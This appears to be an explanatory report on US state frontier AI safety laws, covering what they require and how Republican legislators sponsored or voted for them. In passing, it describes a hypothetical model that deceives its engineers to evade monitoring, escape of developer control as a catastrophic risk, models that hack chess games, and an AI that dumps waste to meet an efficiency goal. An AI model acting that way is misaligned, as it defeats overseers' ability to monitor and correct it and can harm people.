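# Republican sponsors and supporters of state frontier AI safety bills

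## What these bills require and what counts as supporting one

State frontier AI safety bills aim to prevent mass casualties and other very large harms by placing duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, all sponsored by Democrats. Some Republicans voted for the Democratic bills, and others wrote their own in Michigan, Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Louisiana while a Republican White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. The amount of Republican support depends on which bills are included and which actions by a legislator count as support.

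### Which companies and which harms

A frontier model is an AI model at the leading edge of capability. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure than capability, so most of these bills use that to define frontier models. The usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later training that modifies the model. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in later rounds therefore counts as a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

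Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A large developer ("large frontier developer" in California) is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have the heaviest duties.

Outsiders can rarely check the computing figure. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is probably an undercount, since the list rests on estimates. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to thresholds of this kind because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses his objection by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt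 them.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's current text, repeats this definition almost word for word.

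### One developer's year under the California law

The bills commonly require a safety plan, a published risk assessment, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A hypothetical company, Tamarack, can show how these duties apply. Tamarack had revenue of $800 million in 2025 and has one frontier model on the market. It operates in California in 2026, the first year SB 53 applied.

In January Tamarack publishes its safety plan, which California calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk. It must also cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model), any use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models that Tamarack runs only in-house. SB 53 sets no standard for how well the company must do any of this.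 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis before the bill's final votes, describes the approach as "very light-touch", with developers explaining whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law binds Tamarack mainly through another clause, which requires it to follow the plan it has published. If the company materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

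In April Tamarack releases a new model. By the day of release, it publishes a report that gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. The report also summarizes the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Tamarack may include all this in its system card, a technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

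In August Tamarack's engineers find that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a safety incident, and the enacted text of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the company to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Tamarack would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. Theft of the model's weights, however, would trigger a report only if it caused death or bodily injury, because late amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

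In October an engineer on the risk team concludes that Tamarack is ignoring its own plan. The company may not punish her for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or her manager. It must also maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel and, if she uses it, update her every month on what it is doing about her report. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure probably contributed to it, Tamarack must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The new protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors from it.

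Tamarack reviews its plan at the end of the year, as it must at least annually. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each one. A $1 million penalty is 0.125% of Tamarack's revenue. Tamarack writes the promises that the state enforces, so it has some reason to promise little.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audit

SB 53's modest reach is a reaction to a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls SB 1047 the first state or federal bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, the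 ability to shut a model down completely, and independent auditors. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, made developers liable for such harm, and required cloud computing companies to check what their customers were training. Critics argued that the shutdown rule would hurt open-source development, in which anyone may copy and alter a model, and that the cloud rule amounted to surveillance of customers.

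Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for recommendations, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report. Wiener scaled the bill back further to meet opponents' concerns. According to the committee's analysis, the changes included dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

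New York narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a similar way, but only after the legislature had passed it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The version that the legislature approved in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on changes with legislators. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she faulted the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment that she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the whole text with one close to California's and removed the ban on risky releases. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original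 size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and added a requirement that large developers register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. Legislators had removed whistleblower protection from the original bill, and the act contains none, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

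Illinois kept the annual audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Democrats sponsored, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the bill's requirement that developers retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety plan and the audit do not become compulsory for large developers until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

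| Bill | Sponsor | Status, October 2026 | Time to report an incident | Whistleblower protection | Compulsory outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Wiener (D) | Dead: Newsom's veto, September 2024 | 72 hours | Yes | Yes | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat offenses |
| California SB 53 | Wiener (D) | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
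| New York RAISE Act | Gounardes (D), Bores (D) | Law; starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Democratic sponsors | Law; starts January 1, 2027, with plan and audit from 2028 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

### AI bills that are not frontier safety bills

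States have considered hundreds of AI bills, and most have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the more common state laws on bias, discrimination and consumer deception. The types are easiest to tell apart by what brings someone under the law. A chatbot bill applies to services that converse with people, often minors, and governs the conversation, such as how the service responds when a user mentions suicide. An anti-discrimination bill applies when a business uses software to help decide whom to hire, insure or lend to, so much of the burden falls on employers and banks. A deepfake bill applies to people who make or spread a false image or recording of someone. A frontier safety bill applies because of the computing power and money behind a model, before the model has harmed anyone.

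Several Republican bills combine duties toward children who use chatbots with a requirement that frontier developers have a safety plan. Such a bill belongs in the frontier category as long as its frontier duties remain after amendment.

This report excludes the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which is among the best-known AI laws by a Republican, because it has no computing threshold and does not require frontier developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks or report safety incidents to the state. State Representative Giovanni Capriglione sponsored the act, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, violate constitutional rights, or produce child sexual abuse material. It also limits how government agencies may use AI and sets up a program in which companies can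 test products under relaxed rules.

The Texas prohibitions depend on intent. A two-person company that builds a tool in order to discriminate breaks the Texas law, though it falls far below the California thresholds. SB 53 is mainly aimed at cases like a large developer whose carelessness lets a model help someone make a pathogen, but that developer would not violate the Texas prohibitions without a forbidden intent. Capriglione's Texas act is therefore good evidence that a Republican can pass AI regulation in a Republican state, but not evidence of support for frontier safety rules.

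### Sponsoring, cosponsoring and voting

A legislator can support a bill by sponsoring, cosponsoring or voting for it. Some of these acts take more commitment than others, and so are stronger evidence of support.

Sponsoring a bill is the most demanding form of support. The sponsor introduces the bill, devotes staff time and goodwill to it, defends it in hearings and answers the companies that dislike it. Since December 2025, Republican sponsors have also had to contend with an executive order from a president of their own party that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A legislator who takes this on almost certainly wants to be associated with the bill, but sponsorship does not show why, or who drafted the text. The terms also vary by state. California calls the legislator the "author" and uses "sponsor" for an outside organization behind a bill, so SB 53 officially had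 three sponsors, all advocacy groups. Nebraska calls the legislator the "introducer".

A cosponsor formally adds their name to another member's bill. Doing so is voluntary and public but takes little work, so it is fair evidence that a member agrees with the bill's aim but weak evidence that they put effort into passing it. *NY S06953* (2025), BillTrack50's page on the Senate version of the RAISE Act, lists two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, among the bill's 17 sponsors. SB 53 had no Republican cosponsor, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists only two sponsors, both Democrats.

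Voting is the weakest of the three, because bills come up for a vote whether or not a member cares about them. A yes vote identifies supporters only if other members would have voted differently. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously on May 27, 2026. The roll call doesn't distinguish a convinced Republican from an indifferent one or one who followed a colleague's advice, and none of them could have changed the outcome alone. The vote does show that no member present found the bill objectionable enough to oppose it on the record, which is useful evidence about the party but weak evidence about any one member's views. A lone no in a lopsided vote is stronger evidence of a member's position, since that member broke with nearly everyone. An absence shows neither support nor opposition.

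A vote also covers only the text before the chamber that day. The California Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate floor analysis, shows that the Assembly then added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Senate accepted those changes in a concurrence vote of 29 to 8. Only three of the 40 senators had missed the first vote, so at least five of the eight who voted no had voted for the earlier text. The 37 to 0 vote therefore does not show bipartisan support for publishing safety plans. In New York, a yes vote in June 2025 was for a tougher law than the one that takes effect in 2027.

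Nebraska's single-chamber legislature is officially nonpartisan, and candidates appear on the ballot without a party label, so a search of bill records for Republican sponsors can miss its members. Most of them still register with a party and campaign with its backing, so it makes sense to count a senator as a Republican if they are registered as one. Because the chamber has no official party leadership to deliver votes, a Nebraska senator's choice to introduce a bill reflects somewhat more on the senator and less on the party than it would in other states.

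## Republican votes for Democratic bills in California, New York and Illinois

Democrats held large majorities in all three legislatures, so Republican votes did not decide whether any of these bills passed. Republican support varied sharply by state. Two of the 17 Republicans in the California Assembly voted for SB 1047 in 2024. In 2026, at least 32 of the 40 Republicans in the Illinois House voted for SB 315, even though it requires an outside audit that California's SB 53 does not.

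Roll calls don't record why members voted as they did. California's journals list the question, the names and the result but leave out the debate, and the tracking websites copy the same lists. Most of the evidence about motive therefore comes from comparing votes, such as how a member voted on a stricter bill and then on a milder one, or on other Democratic bills the same night.

### SB 1047 in the California Assembly

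On August 28, 2024, the California State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16. Its official record, the *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists votes by surname without party labels. Matching the names to parties shows that two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Nine Republicans voted no: Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Kate Sanchez, Tri Ta and Greg Wallis. The other six (Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey) did not vote.

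Seven Democrats joined Republicans in voting no, but 46 others voted yes, five more than the bill needed to pass.

In the California Assembly, a bill needs a majority of all 80 seats, not just of the members who vote, so a member who withholds a vote hurts the bill as much as one who votes no, without going on record against it. The six Republicans who did not vote on SB 1047 seem to have been present, since all six voted yes on both the bill taken up immediately before it, SB 1187 on housing, and the one immediately after, AB 2146 on product safety.

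Some members may have waited for the result before voting. Fortune (2024) reported the vote that day as 41 to 9, seven yes votes and seven noes short of the final count. Most likely, 14 members recorded their positions after the bill already had the 41 votes it needed. Neither count shows whether Mathis and Waldron were among them. If they were, their votes carried about as little political risk as a yes vote could.

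Both were also close to leaving, and neither was still a member in September 2025. A departing legislator has less reason to worry about donors or a primary challenger, so voting against most of the party is easier. But Jim Patterson was also leaving, and he voted no.

### Earlier votes on SB 1047

The bill met almost no resistance in the spring of 2024. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists two Republicans in favor and three absent in an 11 to 0 Senate committee vote, apparently the one on April 23. On May 21 the full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, with seven members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats, so they may have passed it without any Republican votes.

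Opposition in the Senate had grown by late August, when it accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. At least one senator must have switched from yes to no, since only one had opposed the bill in the earlier vote and seven had been absent.

The Assembly had amended the bill five times between June 5 and August 22, and by August, as Fortune noted, national figures were both praising and attacking it. Assembly committee votes shifted similarly, from 8 to 0 in June to 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 in mid-August. The effects of the amendments and the publicity are hard to separate, but either way the early votes are poor evidence of how members felt about the bill once it might become law.

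The members who voted in June almost certainly knew what the bill was about. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June hearing, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warn of dangers including loss of control of AI systems and possibly human extinction.

### The Senate's two votes on SB 53

The Senate voted unanimously for SB 53 when the bill still dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. At least some Republicans supported that version. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* names the members in a 13 to 0 committee vote, with two not voting. That vote matches only the Senate committee vote of March 25, 2025. Republicans Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Suzette Valladares are among the 13.

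The Senate then passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28. Democrats held 30 seats, so at least seven of the ten Republicans must have voted yes. The Assembly's amendments in July added the duty to publish safety plans.

Opposition took a few weeks to appear. On July 16, eight days after the first of the July amendments, an Assembly committee approved the new version with no votes against it, although a third of its members did not vote. LegiScan shows one vote against the bill in committee on August 29, another on September 11 and seven on the Assembly floor the next day. When the bill returned to the Senate, it passed 29 to 8, with three members absent.

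Those totals do not show which senators changed sides. Every no vote in the Assembly came from a Republican. If the same was true in the Senate, eight of its ten Republicans opposed the final bill, including the five or more who had voted for the earlier one, and at most two could have supported the safety plans.

The Republican senators who voted yes in May and no in September may not have changed their minds. A senator who favored protecting employees who report wrongdoing but opposed new publishing duties for companies would have voted the same way.

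### The Assembly vote on SB 53

The Assembly voted on the final text between 10:11 p.m. and midnight on September 12, 2025. FastDemocracy lists the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez among the 59 yes votes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) also records both voting yes, along with two more Republicans, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson.

Seven of the 20 Republicans voted no: Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Greg Wallis. Nine did not vote: Alanis, Leticia Castillo, Chen, Davies, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey, Joe Patterson and Ta. No Democrat voted no, though five did not vote.

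The nine Republicans who did not vote on SB 53 were apparently in the building, as with SB 1047. All nine voted for SB 451, a gambling bill, immediately before SB 53, and for AB 630, a vehicle bill, two bills later. Most of them probably disliked SB 53, or having to take a side on it, but did not want to be recorded voting no. Some may have thought a no vote would look bad if an AI disaster happened later, and others may have wanted to avoid offending colleagues or companies on one side of the bill. The roll call does not show which reasons applied.

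Twelve Republicans served in the Assembly for both votes, so the same members can be compared on a demanding bill and a much less demanding one.

| Vote on SB 1047, 2024 | Vote on SB 53, 2025 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Dixon, Sanchez |
| No | Not voting | Alanis, Davies, Joe Patterson, Ta |
| No | No | Hoover, Wallis |
| Not voting | Not voting | Chen, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey |

Six of the eight Republicans who had opposed SB 1047 softened their position on SB 53, including Dixon and Sanchez, who supported it. None of the 12 hardened theirs. This is the best evidence from any of the three states that a bill's content mattered to Republicans. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for critical harm and barred some releases, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish a plan and follow it.

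Other explanations are possible. A year had passed, and a member who had voted no on a bill that Newsom later vetoed might have seen SB 53 as the reasonable compromise he had asked for. Two people are a small sample, but the movement was all in one direction, which random changes of mood would be unlikely to produce.

The eight Republicans who joined after the 2024 vote were more hostile to SB 53. Five of them voted no, casting most of the votes against it, but two others, Gonzalez and Johnson, cast half of the Republican yes votes.

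### New York's near-unanimous Senate vote

New York's Republicans backed a much tougher bill. The version of the RAISE Act that reached the Senate floor on June 12, 2025 still contained the ban on risky releases and the higher penalties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that reports on technology law, described the Senate vote as near-unanimous. Republicans held about a third of the Senate's 63 seats, so nearly all of the Republicans who voted must have supported the bill.

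The two Republican cosponsors, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, went further than their colleagues by putting their names to that stricter bill rather than its milder replacement. They therefore supported, at least on paper, a stronger law than any Republican in California voted for in 2025.

Republicans in New York could have cited several reasons to vote no. The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, wrote to the legislature's leaders that developers cannot foresee every harm, that the bill would hurt open-source development, and that companies would withhold advanced models from New York. Congress was also considering blocking state AI laws at the time.

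The bill could still change after the legislature passed it. Hochul's office told IAPP only that she would review it, and Bores had not heard whether she would sign. New York's governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it, as Hochul did here. An experienced senator could have voted yes while expecting her to remove the harshest parts. That possibility is one reason for caution about treating the whole Republican caucus as supporters of a ban on risky releases.

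### SB 315 in the Illinois Senate

In Illinois, the law matches what members voted for more closely than in California or New York. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "Business-Tech". In May 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, replaced the contents with the AI safety bill. The Senate adopted four amendments on May 21 and passed the amended bill the same day by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House made no changes, so members of both chambers voted on the same text, including the annual audit.

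Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats. Even if all 40 voted yes, at least 12 of the 19 Republicans must have voted yes too. At most five Republicans voted no.

Eight Republican senators cosponsored the bill, seven of them after the Senate voted on it. Sue Rezin signed on May 20, the day before the vote. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, signed on May 27, the day the House passed the bill. Chris Balkema and Darby Hills followed on May 28, then Li Arellano, Donald DeWitte and Sally Turner on May 29 and Erica Harriss on May 30.

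Rezin's signature is the most informative of the eight because she signed on when the bill still had to pass both chambers, and a Republican cosponsor could have made it easier for others to vote yes. The other seven senators signed too late to affect the Senate's vote and seem to have wanted to share the credit. They apparently expected the association to help them, or at least not to hurt them, since a legislator gains nothing from sharing credit for a bill that voters or donors dislike.

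### SB 315 in the Illinois House

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 on May 27. Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats, so at least 32 of the 40 Republicans voted for it.

Three House Republicans cosponsored the bill: Tony McCombie, the party's leader in the chamber, Norine Hammond and Jeff Keicher. According to the log, all three signed on before that day's vote. McCombie's support matters most because other members can take it as a sign that voting yes is safe. It might also explain some of the unanimity, since a Republican who knew little about AI could follow McCombie without studying the bill.

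The vote was unanimous, but Democrats were much more enthusiastic about cosponsoring the bill than Republicans. By May 30, 56 of the 78 House Democrats (72%) had signed on, compared with three of the 40 Republicans (8%). The gap was smaller in the Senate, where 24 of 40 Democrats (60%) and eight of 19 Republicans (42%) cosponsored it, although most of those Republicans signed on late. Some of the Democratic signatures were probably routine as well, since the Democratic Speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, was one of the bill's chief House cosponsors.

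Some House members who opposed speeding up the bill later voted for it. On May 25, the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend Rule 21, which governs notice of committee hearings, so that the bill could move faster. Such votes usually divide by party. Two days later, none of the 29 voted against the bill itself. Because only eight members did not vote on it, at least 21 of the 29 must have voted for it.

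The politics were unusually favorable to SB 315. CNHI, a newspaper company, reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to help create a "de facto" national standard by following California and New York. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators hoped to advance a national standard in the absence of a federal one. That goal can appeal to Republicans worried about the burden on business, because matching state laws are cheaper to comply with than conflicting ones. Companies covered by SB 315 already had to publish safety plans in California, so their main new cost was the audit.

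The Illinois votes came after the White House's December 2025 order against state AI laws, while the California and New York votes came before it. Illinois Republicans therefore had more reason than those in the other two states to think that voting yes would annoy their own party's president, but large numbers of them still did.

### Agreement or a cheap vote

Republicans who voted yes may have agreed with the bill, or they may have seen no point in opposing it because they thought it was certain to pass.

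The second explanation, that certain passage was enough to attract a yes vote, fits the California votes poorly. Dixon, Gonzalez, Johnson and Sanchez voted for SB 53 but against other Democratic bills that were also going to pass. In the same sitting, all four voted no on AB 1441, an elections bill that the Assembly passed with 59 yes votes, as many as SB 53 received. They also all opposed AB 1071, a criminal procedure bill, and SB 851, another elections bill, both of which passed.

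These comparisons are imperfect because elections and criminal law divide the parties more than AI does. An uncontroversial bill, such as the gambling bill just before SB 53, can get a yes from all 20 Republicans. But this also counts against the explanation that Republicans voted for SB 53 because they saw it as harmless and inevitable. If California Republicans had seen it that way, most of them should have voted yes, but only four did, and not voting was the easier choice that night.

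Business groups also opposed the California and New York bills. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called the California bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome". NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto New York's. The four California Republicans who voted yes went against a large part of their caucus and a trade association to which Republicans are usually sympathetic. The best explanation seems to be that they agreed with the lighter text, though this is not proven.

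Agreement with the text cannot explain the differences between states, because the mildest bill, SB 53, got the least Republican support. Only 20% of Assembly Republicans in California voted for it. The New York Senate passed its version of the RAISE Act almost unanimously, though that version was much stricter than SB 53. In Illinois, at least 80% of House Republicans voted for SB 315, which copies much of SB 53 and adds an audit.

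Something besides the bills' text must have differed. In Illinois, the likely differences were that both Republican leaders supported the bill and that lobbyists had an interest in matching laws. These made it easy to vote yes, so there is little reason to assume that the 29 or more House Republicans who voted yes without cosponsoring actively supported the bill rather than just having no objection. Rezin, McCombie, Hammond and Keicher more likely supported it, because they signed on before their chambers voted.

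Neither explanation fits New York well. The bill was demanding and a major industry group opposed it, yet hardly any Republicans voted no. Perhaps senators expected Hochul to rewrite it or found its aim hard to oppose in public. Borrello and Palumbo cosponsored the bill, which suggests they agreed with it. The rest of the caucus did not broadly oppose a stringent frontier AI bill, but the vote shows little else about their views.

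The table below gives the floor votes. Where only totals are available, it shows the minimum number of Republican yes votes, assuming every Democrat voted yes. The figures for the final Senate vote on SB 53 are based on the assumption that only Republicans voted no.

| Bill and vote | Text voted on | Republicans yes | Republicans no | Republicans not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate, May 21, 2024 (32–1) | Version before the Assembly's amendments | Unclear | At most 1 | Unclear |
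| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 28, 2024 (48–16) | Final text, with liability and limits on release | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| SB 1047, California Senate, August 29, 2024 (30–9) | Same final text | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 53, California Senate, May 28, 2025 (37–0) | Whistleblowers and a public computing cluster | At least 7 | 0 | At most 3 |
| SB 53, California Assembly, September 12, 2025 (59–7) | Final text, with safety plans and incident reports | 4 | 7 | 9 |
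| SB 53, California Senate, September 13, 2025 (29–8) | Same final text | Probably 2 or fewer | Probably 8 | Probably 2 or fewer |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 12, 2025 (near-unanimous) | Stricter text, with a ban on risky releases | Nearly all who voted | Very few | Unclear |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, May 21, 2026 (52–5) | Final text, with annual audits | At least 12 | At most 5 | At most 2 |
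| SB 315, Illinois House, May 27, 2026 (110–0) | Same final text | At least 32 | 0 | At most 8 |

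## Bills written by Republicans in five states

Republicans in five states wrote their own frontier AI safety bills between June 2025 and March 2026. Sarah Lightner of Michigan introduced the first. Doug Fiefia of Utah, Tanya Storer of Nebraska, Jason Zachary and Ken Yager of Tennessee, and Gregory Miller of Louisiana followed in 2026. By then, California had enacted SB 53 and President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

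None of the bills had become law by October 2026. On several points, they would require more of AI companies than California does.

### Michigan's spending tests and risk threshold

Lightner, a state representative from Springport, introduced HB 4668 on June 24, 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) identifies large developers by what their computing would cost and has no threshold for the amount of computing.

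The bill covers a company only if it has developed a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using computing worth at least $5 million. The models it developed in the past 12 months must also have used computing worth at least $100 million in total. The bill values computing at the US cloud market price at the time, whatever the developer paid.

A company must meet both tests, according to the bill's text and the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a nonpartisan analysis written for House members. *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI As Its Creators Struggle To Control*, a report from the Michigan political news service MIRS, instead joins the tests with "or". Anna Liz Nichols's wording in Michigan Advance could be read either way.

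A start-up that used $20 million of computing on its only model is not a large developer under the bill, though it would be if meeting one test were enough. Few companies could reach $100 million without putting $5 million into at least one model, so coverage nearly always depends on the $100 million test.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations comes to cover companies with smaller budgets, while Michigan's spending threshold still covers only those that spend heavily. A well-funded lab with no revenue could be a large developer in Michigan but not in California, which requires revenue above $500 million. Because of the 12-month window, a company that stopped developing new models for a year would fall outside Michigan's bill even if millions of people still used its old ones.

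Sources also disagree about the bill's threshold for harm. The Michigan bill calls catastrophic risk "critical risk" and defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Nichols mistakenly gave the damage threshold as $100 million. The House Fiscal Agency incorrectly gave it as $1.0 million, which would have made an ordinary ransomware attack on a hospital a critical risk.

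The 100-person threshold is twice California's, but Michigan's list of dangerous events is broader in one respect. It can include any cyberattack that a foundation model carries out or assists. California counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks by a human hacker who uses a model as a tool. If a person inflicts the harm, however, Michigan's bill also requires that the developer's activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

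### Public reports and audits in the Michigan bill

HB 4668 would require a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, called a "safety and security protocol". The company would have to state what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it would do if a model passed that level. The company would choose the level itself, as in California.

The company would also publish a report on its risk assessments every 90 days, covering the period from 120 to 30 days before publication. If the danger its most capable model would pose without safeguards has changed since the previous report, the company must assess that danger, even if it has not released the model. California requires companies to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using models in-house, but Michigan's bill would make the reports public, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

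The annual audit is the Michigan bill's most demanding requirement. SB 53 had dropped the audits included in SB 1047, and Illinois would not enact its own audit rule for another year. Michigan's auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan, but not whether the plan was good enough. The auditor would also look for false statements and improper redactions, and list any passage too vague to test, which would discourage companies from making vague promises. The company would have to open its relevant records to the auditor and publish the report within 90 days.

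The bill's incident reporting rules are weaker than those in California's law. The bill sets no deadline for reporting an incident to the state. It lets the company decide when and to whom it will report incidents, as long as its plan states both.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the rules on plans, reports and audits, and could ask a court to intervene if a company's activities posed an imminent critical risk. The bill creates no liability for the harm itself, so a company that met all its duties and still caused a disaster would owe no fine. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) nonetheless described the bill as making companies liable for preventing cyberattacks and other threats.

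Michigan's bill would cover a broad group of whistleblowers but give them weak protection. It includes contractors, and even unpaid advisors who work on critical risks, whom California leaves out. However, an employee who sues must file within 90 days and prove by clear and convincing evidence that she was about to report a critical risk. California puts that burden of proof on the company. The maximum fine for retaliation under the Michigan bill is $500, compared with $1 million for failing to publish a plan.

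### The crime bill and Lightner's reasons

Lightner paired HB 4668 with HB 4667, which would create an eight-year felony for possessing, developing or using an AI system with the intent to commit a crime, and a four-year felony for making one for someone else to use in a crime. Nichols compares the bill to Michigan's felony firearm law, which adds a penalty when someone commits a felony while carrying a gun. HB 4667 applies to AI systems of any size, so it is not a frontier safety bill.

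The House Judiciary Committee heard testimony on both bills apparently on Wednesday, June 25, the day after Lightner introduced HB 4668. The two press accounts of the hearing include only her reasons for the crime bill. She described a scammer who uses AI to imitate a granddaughter's voice and takes thousands of dollars from the grandmother. She said that prosecutors could charge the scammer with fraud, but that state law does not fully cover the use of AI as a weapon, which would "leave our most vulnerable residents, like a grandma, in legal limbo". According to MIRS, she wanted the law to treat AI as "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty".

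Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project and Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, both AI safety organizations, testified in favor of HB 4668. Kroth told the committee that some advanced models hack the game to win when they are losing at chess. He also described a hypothetical system that dumps toxic waste in a river after being told to make a factory more efficient.

Members of both parties mostly asked practical questions. Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself and committed a crime. Kroth answered that the developer "can be held accountable". HB 4668 would not have settled that question, because its fines are for breaking the bill's own rules. Brian Begole, also a Republican, asked who would police the companies, and Doris said the attorney general would.

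Kelly Breen, a Democrat, was the most skeptical member in these accounts. She worried that an eight-year felony "for any crime" could apply to someone who made a prank call to a bar. Lightner replied, "This is a starting point." Breen also asked about conflict with federal law, given the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation. Doris said his group would support the same bill in Congress but that Congress was moving too slowly.

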